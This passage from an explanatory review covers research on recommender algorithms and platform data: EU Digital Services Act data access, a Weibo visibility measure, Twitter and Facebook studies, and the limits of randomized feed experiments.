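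The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those used each month by at least 10% of the EU population, to give researchers access. The European Commission had proposed the law in December 2020, before the Nature paper appeared. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026.

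Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under paragraph 12, they apply to the platform for data that are public. Under paragraph 4, they can request data that are not public, but a national regulator must first vet the researchers and their project. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has the largest role, with responsibility for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

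The second route could supply what the 2021 agenda lacks. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, who wrote *TED-On* with Wagner and others. Weller said that researchers had asked for data from platforms' tests of new features on some of their users. With such data, they could compare users who had a recommender with similar users who did not, instead of looking for jumps in old records as Malik and Pfeffer did.

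According to Bruns, applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, meet data security standards and apply separately for each platform. They must also study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to elections or to minors. A study of how recommendations spread illegal content would qualify more easily than one that needed the same logs to correct an estimate of homophily.

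The vetting route opened in autumn 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. They had approved none by Weller's lecture on 16 September. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request.

Researchers have a firmer claim to public data, at least formally. In a decision against X, the Commission found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research and that platforms may not reject researchers merely for lacking an institutional affiliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*. But public posts and follower counts do not reveal what the algorithm showed each user.

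## How later studies cited the paper and tested its claim, 2021 to 2026

Some authors cite *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* for a single idea, while others try to carry out its agenda. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) cites it once, together with three other works, to support the point that recommender systems and their users form a feedback loop. The 2023 paper has 17 authors, including Eliassi-Rad, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

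The article still goes beyond the 2021 agenda by naming the data that researchers would need to study such a loop. For each round of retraining, they would have to know what the platform recommended, how users reacted, and how it retrained its recommender on those reactions. Most existing datasets record only what users chose, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain.

Suppose the customers of an online shop buy fewer kinds of product each year. Their tastes may have narrowed on their own, or the recommender may have narrowed them. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest measuring variety again each time the shop retrains its recommender. If variety drops after each retraining and holds steady in between, the recommender is the likelier cause. But if the shop retrains every night, there would be no steady periods to compare.

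Pedreschi and colleagues also describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and others. Each day the software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers discover crimes there, and their reports become new training data, so the software sends them back. Eventually, the simulated pattern of crime no longer resembles the historical records. The simulation extends the 2021 paper's example of arrest records, since the error grows with each round. Ensign and others proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send officers back to a district as it takes in the crimes they discovered there.

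### A measure of visibility on Weibo

Sun, Liu and Waxman (2025) make more use of the 2021 paper in *A dynamical measure of algorithmically infused visibility*. They adopt its term "algorithmically infused society" and present their work as a response to its call for valid measures grounded in theory. They want to measure the visibility of a topic on a platform that ranks topics by algorithm.

Their data come from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site whose Hot Search List shows 50 topics and changes every minute. Sun and colleagues define a topic's visibility as

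V(D) = Σ 1/Rᵢᴰ,

where the sum runs over every minute that the topic spends on the list, and Rᵢ is its rank in that minute. The researcher chooses D, the "discrimination level", which sets how much rank matters. If D is 0, every minute counts equally, and V is simply the number of minutes on the list. If D is 1, a minute at rank 10 counts a tenth as much as a minute at rank 1.

For example, one topic might spend 10 minutes at rank 2 and another 40 minutes at rank 10. Their visibilities are 10 and 40 when D is 0, but 5 and 4 when D is 1, so the order reverses. Neither order is wrong, because the formula doesn't specify whether visibility means lasting long or ranking high.

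Sun and colleagues recorded the list every minute from 17 December 2022 to 8 March 2023. For 23,993 topics, they compared visibility with the total number of times that users had read the topic, with both on a logarithmic scale. At the best-fitting value of D, visibility explained 49% of the variation in reads. The exact value mattered little, since Sun, Liu and Waxman (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, report 48% for an arbitrary choice of 0.80. (The published version gives 80% for that choice, evidently a misprint, because it exceeds the paper's own maximum.)

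The fit varied greatly by subject. Visibility explained 68% of the variation for domestic news and 66% for sport, but only 15% for the category that Weibo calls social news. The best-fitting D ranged from 0.90 for humour to 1.80 for animation and social news. With D at 0.90, a minute at the top of the list counts as much as about eight minutes at rank 10, and with D at 1.80 it counts as much as about 63.

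Sun and colleagues hope their measure can help show whether users or the platform made a topic visible. The formula cannot do this alone, because it contains only ranks and minutes. Two topics with the same history on the list have the same visibility, even if users pushed one up and Weibo placed the other there.

The comparison with reads is also inconclusive. Weibo says its ranking depends partly on viewership, so reads raise a topic's rank, and a high rank attracts more reads. Wagner and colleagues warned about this feedback loop in 2021. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, that Weibo could manipulate the list, and that bots could inflate the reads. They had only the total reads for each topic. Minute-by-minute counts would at least show whether reads tend to rise before or after a topic climbs the list.

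### Friend recommendations and like-minded contacts

Three studies that do not cite the 2021 paper bear more directly on its claim, although Wagner co-wrote one of them. In that study, *Link recommendations* (2022), Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues simulated five recommendation algorithms on artificial networks. Each network had 1,000 accounts, usually with 30% in a minority group, and the researchers varied how strongly each group preferred its own members. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed the account the algorithm ranked highest for it and dropped one existing link at random. None of the algorithms used data on group membership.

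Ferrara and colleagues defined the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank, a score that is higher for accounts with many well-connected followers. Four of the five algorithms reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. When the two groups preferred linking to each other, three algorithms increased the share of the minority's links that stayed within the group, but the minority still lost visibility.

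Modest differences in the starting network could also change the direction of the effect. When both groups had a homophily of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same three algorithms strengthened links to the majority. When homophily was 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, the algorithms could strengthen links within the minority instead. If real networks behave similarly, no standard correction for recommenders will work, because a recommender's effect depends on both its algorithm and the starting network. But Ferrara and colleagues did not check the results against real data, and their simulated users accepted every recommendation.

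Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" recommender, whose launch Su and colleagues had studied. In September 2022, before the American midterm elections, they set up 20 automated accounts, two for each of ten Senate candidates. Each account began by following its candidate. One account in each pair then followed everyone Twitter recommended, and the other followed people whom its existing contacts had retweeted. Both stopped when they had as many contacts as a typical real follower of that candidate.

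The researchers also examined the contacts of 928 real followers. They classed a contact as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets of influential political accounts went to one side, and otherwise as neutral. The table shows the average share of contacts that leaned the same way as the candidate.

| Candidate followed first | Accounts that followed recommendations | Accounts that followed people their contacts retweeted | Real followers |
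|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

Recommendations led to the most politically mixed contacts, and the difference was much greater among Republicans. The common worry is the opposite, that recommenders confine people to like-minded groups. As in the earlier homophily example, platform data would then understate people's preference for their own group.

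However, the retweet accounts do not show what people would do without algorithms. Their contacts could retweet only posts they had seen, often in a feed that Twitter's software had ranked. The automated accounts also accepted every suggestion, whereas real followers ignore many.

The audit also shows how a poor choice of measure could mislead a researcher. Researchers often look for echo chambers by checking whether a person's contacts have many links to one another. On the Democratic side, the recommended contacts had 18% of all possible links among themselves, compared with 7% for contacts from retweets. On the Republican side, the figures were 19% and 13%. By this measure, Twitter's recommendations produced stronger echo chambers, even though the recommended contacts had more varied politics.

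Duskin and colleagues used only a few accounts, and Twitter suspended one of them. The accounts never posted anything, and each started from a single contact, so chance choices early on may have influenced what came later. Nobody can repeat the audit in the same form, because Twitter has since restricted access to its data.

### News on Facebook, 2021 to 2024

In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing people less news and political content. It extended this policy to all users in 2022 and announced its end in January 2025. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), Talaga, Wertz and colleagues examined users' reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations between January 2016 and February 2025. For comparison, they collected about 396,000 posts from 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and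 the National Football League.

Reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the news organisations did not post less. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78%.

Talaga and colleagues used a statistical method to find the points at which the pattern of reactions changed, and only then looked for Facebook announcements around those dates. The average fell from 1,793 to 1,185 reactions per post around April 2022 and from 845 to 520 around June 2023, then rose from 633 to 1,193 around December 2024.

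To estimate how much of each drop was due to the policy, they subtracted the change on the other pages over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. A statistical test detected no difference between their trends before 2021. Both drops were significantly larger for news pages than for the others.

Matching drops to announcements is weaker evidence than it looks. Talaga and colleagues list 399 announcements in about nine years, roughly one every eight days, so almost any turning point would have one nearby. The recovery is more convincing, because reactions nearly doubled around the time the policy ended, which a gradual loss of interest in news among Americans would not explain. But Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may explain part of the increase.

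The policy may also have affected the comparison pages. If Facebook shows people less news, other posts fill their feeds, and some of those may come from Netflix or Walmart. The gap between the two groups would then overstate how much the news pages lost. The 78% fall does not depend on this comparison.

Even with these doubts, the study is strong evidence that an algorithm can change what platform data appear to measure. A researcher using Facebook reactions to track public interest in news would have concluded that interest collapsed after 2021, although visits to some of the same news organisations' websites remained fairly stable. Comparisons between news sources would also have changed. Low-quality sources received more reactions per post than high-quality ones around the 2020 election, but there was no significant difference during the years of reduced visibility.

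Talaga and colleagues used reactions as a proxy for how many people saw a post, because only Facebook has the full data on views. Facebook's announcement of the policy also helped them. An unannounced change could have caused the same fall, but researchers would have had much less reason to suspect the algorithm.

### What randomized experiments can miss

Randomly assigning users to different feeds removes the need to find a suitable comparison group. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and others, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. As Sun and colleagues note, these users spent much less time on the platforms and engaged less with what they saw. That result directly supports the 2021 paper, because similar people left different records under different feeds.

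*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews this experiment and related ones. Facebook's usual algorithm showed people more uncivil posts and more posts from like-minded sources than the newest-first feed did. Effects on political attitudes were smaller and less consistent. Some researchers have taken such results as evidence that the platforms do little to polarize society, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that an experiment on individuals cannot establish this.

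One reason is spillover between users. A person with a newest-first feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and then shared, so the experiment removes only part of the algorithm's influence. Effects on individuals can also multiply as they spread. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message that let people tell friends they had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes among those who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals alone would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

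Short experiments can also miss feedback between algorithms and users. For instance, YouTube's recommender and its viewers' preferences may influence each other too slowly for an experiment to capture. If an experiment changes the feed for only a small share of users, the algorithm also still learns mostly from everyone else.

Another difficulty is that removing a cause may not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. These users would forget little, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them little. Likewise, years of recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and a few weeks with another feed will not change that.

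Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that experiments on individuals will usually underestimate the effects on society. That is plausible, but they concede that overestimates are also possible, because some kinds of feedback dampen an effect as it spreads. A result near zero could also mean that the effect is small.

Facebook's usual feed also changed in November 2020, when the company tried to improve the quality of news. Talaga and colleagues cite an analysis of browsing data which found that this effort reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers. Anyone comparing feeds that month would have been testing newest-first order against an unusual version of the algorithm. More generally, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Visibility Allocation Systems* that platforms change so often that it can be unclear which version a study evaluated and whether its findings still apply.

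Two newer experiments took place on X. Piccardi and others (2025) did not need the company's cooperation, because their volunteers installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down the feed. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this affected people's feelings about the other party more than the experiments with Meta had. They suggest that changing the posts directly may have left less room for spillover. But the experiment tested only one way of reordering X's feed, so it could not show what the algorithm as a whole does.

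Gauthier and others (2026) switched some X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others in the opposite direction. They found political effects only among those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see this as a clear case of an effect that does not reverse when its cause is removed. Another possible explanation is that many users had probably chosen their original feed, so the two groups may have been different kinds of people who would react differently to any change.

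Researchers could capture more of the spillover by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same feed, so that friends could not pass on posts from a different one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies have long tested their own features this way, whereas the academics who worked with Meta randomized individuals. Group designs need far more users for the same precision, and they are imperfect on a platform like Facebook because almost any group of friends has links to people outside it.
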